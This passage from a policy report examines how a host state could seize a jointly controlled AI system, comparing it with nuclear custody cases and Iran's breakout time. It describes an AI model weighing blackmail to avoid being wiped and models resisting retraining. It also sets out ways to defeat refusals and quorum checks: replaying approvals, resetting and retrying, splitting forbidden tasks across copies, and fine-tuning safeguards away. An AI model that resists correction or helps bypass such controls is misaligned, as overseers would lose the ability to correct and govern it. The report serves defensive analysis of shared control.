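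Trained refusal appeals to B and C because it is stored in the weights, along with the model's abilities. A could escape the licence check by moving the weights to unlicensed accelerators, but the refusal would move with them, and A could not disable it by removing a separate component. The refusal would still fail if A could get the model to comply by faking a quorum's approval, or could alter the model so that it stopped checking for one.

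### Staged approval

A language model could in principle check B's and C's signatures itself, but this takes long, exact calculations with very large numbers, so it would normally call an ordinary program and read the result. Because A runs that program, A can replace it with one that always reports a valid signature.

If the model verified signatures itself, using public keys learned in training, A still could not forge a signature but could reuse an old one. Licensed chips prevent this by generating a fresh random number for each licence. A language model has no random number source of its own. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, and software on A's machines picks one using random numbers that A can control. The model also has no clock, and it has a record of earlier conversations only if the software supplies one. A could therefore save a conversation just after a genuine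 approval and resume from that point repeatedly. The model would receive the same input each time, so it could not detect the reuse.

B and C could limit the damage by approving specific tasks. If they had approved a search for weaknesses in A's own power grid, A could replay the approval only for that task. But A also describes the grid to the model, so A could submit the plans of B's grid labeled as its own. A could also divide a forbidden project into small tasks that look harmless and give each to a different copy of the model.

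The model receives only the information A gives it, and A can reset it after every failed attempt. A human official in the same position could contact other people, observe their surroundings, and remember earlier lies. If a faked approval had a 1 per cent chance of working, 100 independent attempts would give A a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 would give A more than a 99 per cent chance.

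*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives an example of how a model weighs this kind of evidence. In one of its fictional office scenarios, Anthropic's Claude model learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. After extra training, the model decided against blackmail, noting that the company's leaders had endorsed the wipe and judging that this "seems like proper process". The researchers wanted this behaviour, but the model's only evidence was a set of emails, and A could write such emails too.

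The trainers could make the model more suspicious, but it would then refuse more tasks that had genuine approval. If it wrongly rejected one approval in a thousand, and the site handled a million approved tasks a day, it would refuse 1,000 legitimate tasks a day. A suspicious model would also give C's spies a way to stop the system, by planting false reports of a coup where the model would read them.

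### Changing the weights

Once A has readable weights, A can retrain the model or interfere with it while it runs, and no longer needs to deceive it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who host a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose users are in the same position as A with a stolen copy. The experiments concern ordinary safeguards against harmful requests, which are easy to remove because the training that adds them changes the model so little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper". A refusal that depends on a quorum would presumably be no harder to remove.

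Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards that would survive retraining. During training, their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model, measures how the model would behave afterwards, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, which lasted 500 training steps by default. They assumed that an attacker would not spend a large fraction of the computing power originally used to train the model.

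TAR suppressed knowledge well. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent, an unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent. After the attacks, models with other safeguards averaged between 61 and 66 per cent, while the TAR model averaged 35.2. But the version of TAR that protected refusals, which is closer to what B and C need, helped only slightly. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, against 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

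Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that even the better result depended partly on chance. They ran three of the original attacks on the knowledge version five times each, with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the score back to about 45 per cent. In the repeats, each attack brought it above 60 per cent at least once. The protected model was also much less useful than before. Its score on school maths problems had fallen from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent, and it often answered simple biology questions with nonsense.

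Newer defences have not done much better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. Five of the models had special defences, one of which was TAR. The researchers counted only results where the model's score on a general test fell by at most 10 per cent. They measured compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and under the worst attack every model scored above 0.74. They also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred.

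In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models protected by TAR or a newer defence called SEAM without retraining them. They used two well-known methods that need few resources. Before the attacks, fewer than 10 per cent of harmful requests succeeded in most of their tests. Afterwards, between 16 and 96 per cent did. The table gives the results of one test on a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

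| Safeguard | Harmful requests that succeeded before | After the more effective method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

These figures slightly overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as successful if any of 96 variations worked. However, ten well-chosen variations achieved about 85 per cent as much on average. TAR looks much the best of the three here, but Hossain and colleagues found that retraining still defeats it. Kuo and colleagues think that current defences fail because they leave the harmful knowledge in the model. They propose an extra stage of training that would make their own attacks 10 to 20 per cent less successful, but this would barely hinder a government.

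SEAM, the software counterpart of an enclosure that destroys its contents, arranges the weights so that retraining the model for harmful purposes also ruins its general abilities. But A can copy the weights as often as it likes, so it loses only some computing time with each failed attempt, not an accelerator.

### Withholding knowledge

Removing a subject from the training data gives a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse to discuss it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to dangerous biology and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter searched for documents containing suspicious terms, and in some versions a small model then reviewed those documents. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

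The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. This was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid some of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This is probably because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, while a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights.

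Even the longest of these attacks, though, was small by a government's standards. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 accelerators. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the likely cost at about $200. The 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train each model originally.

According to the post, nobody seems to have rigorously studied how resistance changes with model size. If a trillion-weight model needed the same 300 million tokens, one rack of 72 Rubins could process them in about an hour, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier. If it needed a thousand times as many, A's whole site could process them in less than two hours, though A might find it harder to obtain that much text on the subject.

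There is also an easier way round the filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous knowledge when someone included a relevant passage in the prompt. A second safeguard, added after training, largely prevented this. But when they supplied the passage and also retrained the model, they defeated every defence they tested.

The larger difficulty for shared control is that A, B and C want the model for its abilities. They might agree to leave out knowledge of biological weapons, which none of them should be making. But a model that helps two states find flaws in software or plan a defence must contain the relevant knowledge, which is still there when A uses the model alone. Leaving out knowledge therefore cannot enforce a quorum.

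*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a possible compromise. Dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful uses, would be isolated in modules that an operator can switch on or off. B and C could keep such a module encrypted until a quorum approved its use. But after the first approved use in A, the module would be as exposed as any other readable weights.

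### Values instead of rules

The trainers could also try to give the model values that would lead it to refuse a usurper, instead of a rule about signatures. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation usurpers have usually needed and who could refuse. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it by a fair process and acting openly, and whether it remains subject to checks such as courts and elections. After a seizure, however, A would supply the evidence for these judgments.

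How well such values take hold depends on how the developer teaches them. Kutasov and colleagues gave a Claude model chances to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, but faced no temptation itself, worked as well as the largest set of these examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

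The improvements survived further training, which is encouraging. But the model's own developer did that training to make the model less harmful, so B and C can infer little from it about retraining by an opponent. Kutasov and colleagues also found that one of the older models behaved considerably worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, a change A could make in a minute.

Training the model on dilemmas that closely resembled the test improved its score on that test but not on a broader, automated audit of its behaviour. B and C could make the same mistake if they trained the model on imaginary seizures and then tested it on similar ones.

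Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims and values its developers want, often generalises poorly. Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A seizure would test this training severely, because trainers have few real seizures to learn from and none that involved a shared AI system. A model that refuses a general who announces a coup might still help an official who supports the coup by asking it to reschedule fuel deliveries and draft a press release.

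B and C could try to check the model's motives by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey warns that this may become less reliable, because capable models now do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Losing this check would matter most if A had trained the model, since A could have built in a hidden exception for itself.

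### Resisting seizure and accepting correction

Suppose B and C managed to train a model to resist any change made without a quorum. A month later C holds an election, and the model refuses to recognise the new minister's approval because it has learned to treat sudden changes of government as suspicious. All three states agree that this is a fault and that they have to retrain the model to correct it, but the model may regard them as illegitimate and resist the retraining.

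If the weights are merely hard to retrain, as TAR intends, the states can still correct the model. They can keep a copy from before they added the protection, encrypted under the quorum's key and stored outside A, and train a corrected version from that. This takes time and computing power, and the unprotected copy becomes the file that A would most like to steal.

The conflict is harder to escape if the model acts against retraining, for example by deceiving its trainers or copying itself to another machine. A model that would blackmail Kyle to prevent an unlawful wipe might also blackmail him to prevent a lawful one, since it can judge lawfulness only from the emails. B and C cannot solve this by requiring a signature for retraining, because a training program changes the weights directly, regardless of what the model would have decided about the signature. The model can influence the outcome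 only through the answers it gives during training. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in October 2026 that researchers had seen models reason about how training would change them or their successors.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authority. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage their work, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic puts human oversight first because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, which people need to be able to correct.

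A model trained along these lines would stop working for A but would let A retrain it. That is probably the right choice while nobody can fully check a model's values. A model that resisted retraining could do great harm if its judgement were wrong, and B and C could not be sure of stopping it. With a model that allows retraining, however, B and C have to rely on hardware, or on their own response, to keep A from retraining it.

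### Refusal as a delay

Even if engineers can remove the model's refusal, it may still stop people without their skills. The officers who enter A's data centre on the day of the seizure may have access to little more than the model's interface. While protected hardware prevents A from retraining the model, A has to rely on deceiving it.

Trained refusal is also useful before any seizure. Suppose a minister in A wants the model to search a political rival's messages. If the model is trained to refuse, the minister has to fake an approval convincingly or find a team that can retrain the model, instead of just finding one person with a password. More people would then know about the plan, making it harder to keep secret.

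After an open seizure, it seems more likely that A would need days than months to remove a refusal and test the result. The computation should take hours at most on A's machines, and A can practise beforehand on open-weight models. Testing could take longer. When Hossain and colleagues ignored the damage to a model's general abilities, some attacks produced models that complied with harmful requests but might be too impaired to give much practical help. A would want to rule this out before trusting the model with a military operation. Even a short delay may be useful if B and C are ready to act during it.

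Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. B and C could rate their model's refusal the same way by giving a trusted team a copy of the weights and equipment like A's, then timing how long the team needs to overcome it. The team should repeat each attack with many random seeds, and B and C should expect A's engineers, who helped build the model, to be faster.

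## What nuclear weapons show about codes and custody

No state has yet seized a shared AI system, so every estimate of how long B's and C's safeguards would last is partly a guess. There is some evidence from nuclear weapons, which states have sometimes had on their soil while another state had the codes.

### Locks meant for allies

Around 1960, American inspectors visited airfields in Germany and Turkey where aircraft were ready to take off with American nuclear bombs. The pilots were German and Turkish, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

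The United States then developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock inside the weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that PALs are meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that the original motivation was concern about allies. Those allies were in much the same position as A, because they had agreed to the arrangement and the weapons were on their own airfields.

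A permissive action link (PAL) resembles a signature check more than a decryption key, because the bomb is complete and a switch keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. Designers soon recognised that a technician could bypass the first versions fairly easily. To make this harder, they moved the lock deep inside the weapon and later added a protective skin that ruins the weapon if anyone breaks through it.

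The codes are short. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists locks with four or six digits, and the newest known type takes 12. At one attempt every ten seconds, a thief could try all one million six-digit codes in about 116 days, so later locks limit the number of attempts. If the limit were ten (an invented figure), the thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing the code. On the most advanced types, too many wrong codes disable the weapon until the factory rebuilds it, whereas training a language model to refuse does not limit the number of attempts.

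Experts have described the strength of these locks differently. In 1976 an American admiral, Gerald Miller, told Congress only that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that even someone with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed unable to set off the newest types without the code. No state is publicly known to have tested this on a captured weapon.

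The earliest locks can only have delayed a thief, because a three-digit combination lock has 1,000 settings, which someone could try in less than three hours. That delay could still be useful if American troops were close enough to recover or destroy the weapon. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have PALs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy them rather than let anyone launch them without President Kennedy's permission.

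The United States was also slow to fit the locks. In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey), the US defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL and that some commanders from those countries wanted the weapons. Fitting PALs to the rest took two more years. In 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

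The armed forces caused part of the delay by resisting PALs for a long time. A lock that stops a thief can also prevent troops from carrying out a legitimate order. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this as a tension between negative control, which prevents unauthorised use, and positive control, which ensures that authorised use works. A former launch officer has said that the unlock code at American missile silos was eight zeros for years, though the Air Force denies it. B and C should expect similar pressure from the people who run the data centre, who will want long licences and a file key stored on site.

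### Ukraine and the codes in Moscow

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) lists 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with more than 1,000 nuclear cruise missiles, and almost 2,900 tactical weapons. The tactical weapons had all gone to Russia by June 1992, but the long-range ones stayed for years.

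On paper, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were to decide jointly on any use of the weapons, over a special telephone line. However, only the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces had the authority to launch. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, Yeltsin allegedly also signed a secret decree that let him skip the consultation in an emergency.

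SIPRI reports that the other three states asked for a key of their own and did not get one. Ukraine also wanted a "blocking button" to veto launches from its territory. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) describes an April 1992 meeting where the head of a Ukrainian missile-guidance firm confirmed that this was impossible without Russia's consent. If threshold cryptography had made launching a missile in Ukraine require shares of a code from both Moscow and Kyiv, Yeltsin could not have dispensed with Ukraine's approval by decree. But it would have done much less to stop Ukraine from trying to bypass the locks on the missiles in its territory.

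Estimates of how long that work would have taken range from several months to 18 months. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, thought that if Ukraine seized the missiles intact and Russia let it happen, Ukraine might quickly bypass the Russian locks and then retarget the missiles within "several months". Senior Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine would need six months to a year to break the codes, and that it was most interested in the cruise missiles and bombs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts' estimate of 12 to 18 months for complete operational control.

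SIPRI was more sceptical and considered retargeting the long-range missiles "probably impossible" without precise satellite measurements of the Earth, which Ukraine did not have. But it noted that the blocking devices on one of the two missile types, the SS-19, were largely Ukrainian-made. A's engineers could have the same advantage if they had helped to design the accelerators' locks.

These figures are hard to compare, because some cover only the codes and others include new targets. The Russian officers also had a reason to make Ukraine look dangerous, and nobody tested the estimates. Still, the longest is only a year and a half, even for a new state in a severe economic crisis. That delay would be too short if B and C needed two years to respond to a seizure.

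Even if Ukraine had defeated the locks, the missiles would have been of limited use to it. Budjeryn told Arms Control Today in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022) that Ukraine could have established control "with some effort", but that Soviet designers had built the missiles to fly 10,000 kilometres or more. According to SIPRI, the SS-24 could not hit targets closer than about 2,000 kilometres, and although the SS-19 could, Ukraine was unable to maintain it properly. A shared AI model would probably be much more useful to whoever seized it, because the three states would have built it to do almost any kind of work.

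Budjeryn finds that hardly anyone in Ukraine's leadership wanted to keep the weapons permanently as a deterrent. The Chernobyl disaster had turned many people against everything nuclear, and politicians feared that a nuclear force tied to Moscow would keep the country tied to it too. Ukraine also lacked the money to build the missing parts of a weapons industry. Its foreign ministry warned in 1993 that keeping the weapons would violate international rules, and later warned of isolation and sanctions. The government mostly wanted recognition that the weapons were Ukraine's to give up, and fair compensation for them.

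Ukraine got part of this. Under an agreement of January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads. That December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed assurances that they would respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left in May 1996 according to Budjeryn, or in June according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents. Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full invasion in 2022.

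The codes in Moscow prevented Ukraine from using the missiles immediately, and Ukraine gave them up largely because it needed Western money and recognition, and Russian fuel. A rich and well-established A might need nothing comparable from B and C. Ukraine also gained a good deal from weapons it could not launch, so A might keep a locked AI system as a bargaining chip. Russia later broke the written assurances it had given Ukraine, so A would be unlikely to return the system in exchange for similar ones.

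### Bombs at Incirlik during a coup

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Outside analysts believed that the United States was keeping about 50 B61 nuclear bombs in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, though the United States does not confirm where it keeps such weapons. Tanker aircraft from the base refuelled the plotters' fighter jets. After the coup failed, the authorities cut the base's mains electricity, and it ran on generators for nearly a week. The Turkish general who commanded the base had been arrested by 17 July.

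No public account describes anyone trying to reach the bombs, which had American guards as well as PALs, so the incident is poor evidence of how long the locks would have held. But it shows how quickly the host can change. B and C may make their agreement with a government in A that they trust, then find a group of officers in control of the data centre a few months later.

Locks are likely to work better against coup plotters than against an established government. Plotters have to win within days, and they would have trouble assembling a team of chip specialists while fighting for control of the capital. A lock that held for a month might outlast the coup. A government that seizes the chips can bring in its best laboratories and keep working for as long as necessary.

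### North Korea's broken seals

North Korea agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. On 22 December 2002, North Korea began removing the seals and disabling the cameras, and the inspectors had left by the end of the month. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb less than four years later, on 9 October 2006.

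The seals worked as intended, because the IAEA knew at once that the freeze was over. But they did not protect the 8,000 used fuel rods at the site, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. When North Korea let American specialists visit in January 2004, the rods' storage pool was empty. In February 2005, the country announced that it had nuclear weapons. It may well have had a usable bomb long before the test, so the interval is better treated as an upper limit on the time it needed.

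Other governments made little use of this time. They held talks, but the United Nations Security Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until five days after the test. A military attack would have been very dangerous because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. B and C might likewise have a clear warning and plenty of time, but no response they were willing to carry out.

### The plan to make seizure pointless

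*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the US State Department on how to control atomic energy, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. It assumed that no guard or inspector could stop a determined host, and it rejected a simple ban backed by inspections. It proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, control uranium supplies and run every plant that could make material for bombs, leaving only safer activities to individual nations.

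The Authority's plants would still have to be in some country, and the consultants did not think the Authority could defend them against that country's army. They wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations according to a plan in the Authority's charter. If one nation seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage".

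They also wanted a long delay between a seizure and a useful supply of weapons. The Authority would keep its stocks of dangerous material small and, where practical, denature them by mixing in other material that made them unsuitable for bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put the warning time at "a year or more", counted from the seizure until the nation had enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. The consultants expected the seizure itself to be an unmistakable sign of danger.

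The plan never took effect. The United States put a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan the same month, but the nations adopted neither. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises these two proposals among others. One difficulty was the period before the balance existed. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that the dangerous plants would still be in the United States throughout the transition, so that a breakdown would leave it in "a favorable position". A Soviet reader could draw the same conclusion and be worried by it. B and C would be in a similar position to the Soviet Union if A's data centre opened several years before theirs.

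Applied to AI, the plan would give each of the three states its own data centre, with a copy of the model and a third of the accelerators. If A seized its site, B and C would still have the same model and twice as many accelerators between them, so they would not have to rely on a lock to prevent a monopoly. But if each state could use its copy freely, all three would have powerful AI systems, and none of those systems would be under shared control.

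A two-of-three quorum could partly offset A's seizure. Suppose all three copies stay encrypted and all three sites need licences, which any two parties can approve. After the seizure, B and C could immediately continue using their own sites while A was still trying to defeat its locks. The locks would then have to last only until B and C had reorganised, which might take days. If all three parties had to approve, A could refuse and lock B and C out of their own machines.

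The year of warning is harder to reproduce for AI. It came from the time needed to produce bomb material in quantity and turn it into weapons, and a trained model needs no such work. Encryption and withheld knowledge would delay A, as denaturing would, but unless they held for months, A would have a usable system long before the consultants' year was over.

### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear weapons are in storage almost all the time, and PALs suit this well. According to War on the Rocks, PALs are intended to keep warheads and bombs safe in transit and storage. In 1993 Blair proposed supplementing the locks by taking Ukraine's warheads off their missiles and putting them in depots where American, Russian and Ukrainian inspectors would always be present. Anyone who wanted to use a warhead would first have had to get it past the inspectors and back onto a missile. But an AI system is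 useful only while it runs, so A would probably seize it already loaded, like a bomb that is unlocked and on the aircraft.

Warheads can also be counted and, unlike model weights, can't be copied. Each warhead that Ukraine sent back to Russia by train left one fewer in Ukraine. If A agreed to give back the joint model after a seizure, it could return every accelerator but keep a copy of the weights on a disk, and B and C would have no reliable way to find out. A settlement like Ukraine's might therefore not end A's access to the model. Copying also makes a single success more valuable to a thief, who would get only one bomb by defeating one PAL.

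B and C have one advantage over the owner of a stolen bomb. Accelerators stop as soon as the power fails, and if they depend on weekly licences, they could stop within days of a seizure. A warhead in a bunker needs neither power nor a licence, and if neglected it deteriorates over years. It does need maintenance, and Russia in Global Affairs notes that emergency work on Soviet warheads had to take place at the manufacturer's site, which gave Russia some leverage over Ukraine.

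Anyone who forced open a bomb at Incirlik would also have faced the United States, which had thousands more. Ukraine faced Russia, which had inherited more than two thirds of the Soviet arsenal. A captor could do terrible harm with a few weapons, but could not have disarmed either the United States or Russia. The locks on those weapons therefore never had to protect the whole balance of power by themselves. In the original example, all the machines are in A, so B and C have no second AI system to counter the first.

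The comparison is weakest where the captured system can help its captor unlock it, which a bomb cannot do. A capable AI model might search the licence software for flaws, or plan the physical attack on the chips and interpret the results of each failed attempt. A could put thousands of copies to work on this from the first hour until the last licence that B and C had signed expired. The Ukrainian estimates were based on human engineers working at human speed, so they may be much too long when an AI can do some of the work.

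## Breakout time and the speed of the response

Diplomats negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme had to decide how much warning other countries would need if Iran broke its promises. They measured this by breakout time, the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, that usually means 25 kilograms of highly enriched material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. To keep it at a year or more for at least ten years, the 2015 agreement limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas.

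The limit on the stock mattered because a state that already holds enriched uranium has less work left to make a weapon. Reaching 20 per cent enrichment takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, so a state with a large stock at that level has only about 10 per cent of the effort left. Similarly, whoever has the readable weights of a trained AI model does not have to repeat the training.

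The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By May 2025, American military intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

### What the one-year figure left out

Both supporters and critics of the agreement judged it largely by this number, though Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* defended the deal while accepting that reasonable people could disagree about relying on the number. Turning a bomb's worth of uranium gas into a bomb takes further steps. In 2015, American intelligence thought that these would also take Iran a year, but that Iran could do them while it enriched the uranium, so the total was still about a year. An Israeli estimate that leaked in 2020 gave six months for the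 material and about two years for the bomb.

FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) added that a single untested bomb would be of little use. It distinguished nominal breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, from effective breakout time, the time needed to produce enough to be reasonably sure of a working weapon.

Other omissions made the figure look too long. It covered only the sites Iran had declared, although American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls this route a "sneak-out". Iran could also store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them, and FPRI cited analysts who could not think of any way to disable them that would take more than six months to reverse. FPRI also warned that Iran might disguise the start of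 a breakout as a plant breakdown or a delayed shipment.

Iran's breakout time was also bound to shrink. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* quotes President Obama's admission that it would have shrunk "almost down to zero" by years 13 to 15 of the deal. Restoring the old limits later would not have given Iran's rivals the full year back, because Iran had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges. A's engineers would likewise remember what they had learned about the locks.

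Critics disagreed about how much time would be enough. JINSA (2022), a think tank critical of the agreement, warned that less than two months might be too short to detect a breakout and respond effectively. FPRI thought that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the plants, and that extra months would help only if Iran might change its mind partway through, which FPRI doubted. These views are compatible, since negotiating takes longer than bombing. But even a quick strike may miss the most important material. According to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, but about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived, most of it probably in tunnels. A copy of the joint model's weights would be much easier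 to hide than that uranium.

### The comparison for a shared AI system

For a shared AI system, breakout time runs from the start of the seizure until A has a usable system outside shared control. A may have to bypass the protections, retrain a model that refuses to work for it, and get the system running. Meanwhile B and C have to detect the seizure, decide what to do, and do it. They can finish some time after the breakout, because A still needs to turn the system into an advantage they cannot reverse. Shared control therefore holds if:

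*detection + decision + action < breakout + time to an irreversible advantage*

Breakout time and response time are both measured from A's first move. If A seizes the data centre openly, B and C notice within minutes. If A begins by tampering in secret, both times start when it alters the first accelerator, and B and C may take months to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests counting the chips and jointly watching everything that enters or leaves the site, and rates both measures as highly feasible within two years. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are on and off, so that A would have to explain why an accelerator had been off for long enough to open it.

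Some steps can overlap, as they could in Iran. A cannot retrain the model before it has readable weights. But once it has those and a few unlocked accelerators, one team can retrain and test the model while another unlocks more accelerators. B and C can also save time by agreeing on a response in advance, or by preparing one while still arguing about whether to use it.

The number of accelerators affects only some of the steps. A has to find a way past the locks once, and has to remove the model's refusals once, however large the data centre is. If the method works on one accelerator at a time, unlocking takes:

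*number of accelerators × hours for each ÷ number of benches*

### Three illustrations

The numbers in these cases are invented, except where they come from calculations earlier in the report.

Suppose A has readable weights and a proven way to remove the licence check, and wants 10,000 unlocked accelerators. Unlocking each one takes two hours at a bench, and A has 20 benches. The work takes 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks if the benches never stop, or 18 weeks with one eight-hour shift a day.

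A would need the full six weeks to have 2,500 copies of the model running, but it could start using the model much sooner. Four accelerators can hold one copy, so the first could be running after about two hours, and 20 after eight hours. Iran would have had little use for a single bomb, but one copy of a very capable model might be enough to find a way into B's military networks. B and C therefore need to estimate breakout time separately for each thing they fear A might do.

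In the second case, the model is already running on all 40,000 accelerators and has a week left on its licence. Breakout time is zero, and A has a week to gain an irreversible advantage with 10,000 copies. When the licence expires, the accelerators stop, even if B and C have done nothing. But if A sets up the same 20 benches on the first day, it will have unlocked 1,680 accelerators by the end of the week. It will then drop from 10,000 copies to 420 and add 60 a day.

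A breakout time of zero may also make B and C more likely to attack before A has done anything. American intelligence said in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but the strikes went ahead anyway. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that being close to a bomb did not protect Iran, and that its security declined as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025.

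In the third case, the joint model is still encrypted, so A has to train a replacement. Suppose this takes 10^26 operations, as many as the larger of the two training runs in the earlier table. If A unlocks 10,000 accelerators before it starts training, and then runs them at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the unlocking takes about 42 days and the training another 17. If the training program can add each accelerator as soon as it is unlocked, A finishes in about 37 days, about three weeks sooner and before it has unlocked all 10,000.

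### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the first case and assumes that A needs all 10,000 accelerators before it can do anything decisive. Retraining takes a week and runs alongside the unlocking. A then needs three days to get the full system running and 30 days to gain an irreversible advantage. B and C need one day to detect the seizure, 14 to decide and 30 to act. These times are also illustrative.

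| What changes | Days until A's advantage is irreversible | Days until the response takes effect | Margin for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 45 | 30 days |
| Retraining takes three weeks | 75 | 45 | 30 days |
| A still has to find a method, which takes 60 days | 135 | 45 | 90 days |
| A has 200 benches | 40 | 45 | 5 days too late |
| One software flaw unlocks every accelerator at once | 40 | 45 | 5 days too late |
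| A needs only 2,500 accelerators | 43 | 45 | 2 days too late |
| B and C take 60 days to decide | 75 | 91 | 16 days too late |
| B and C have agreed in advance and decide in one day | 75 | 32 | 43 days |
| A needs only three days to gain its advantage | 48 | 45 | 3 days |
| A needs a year to gain its advantage | 410 | 45 | A year |

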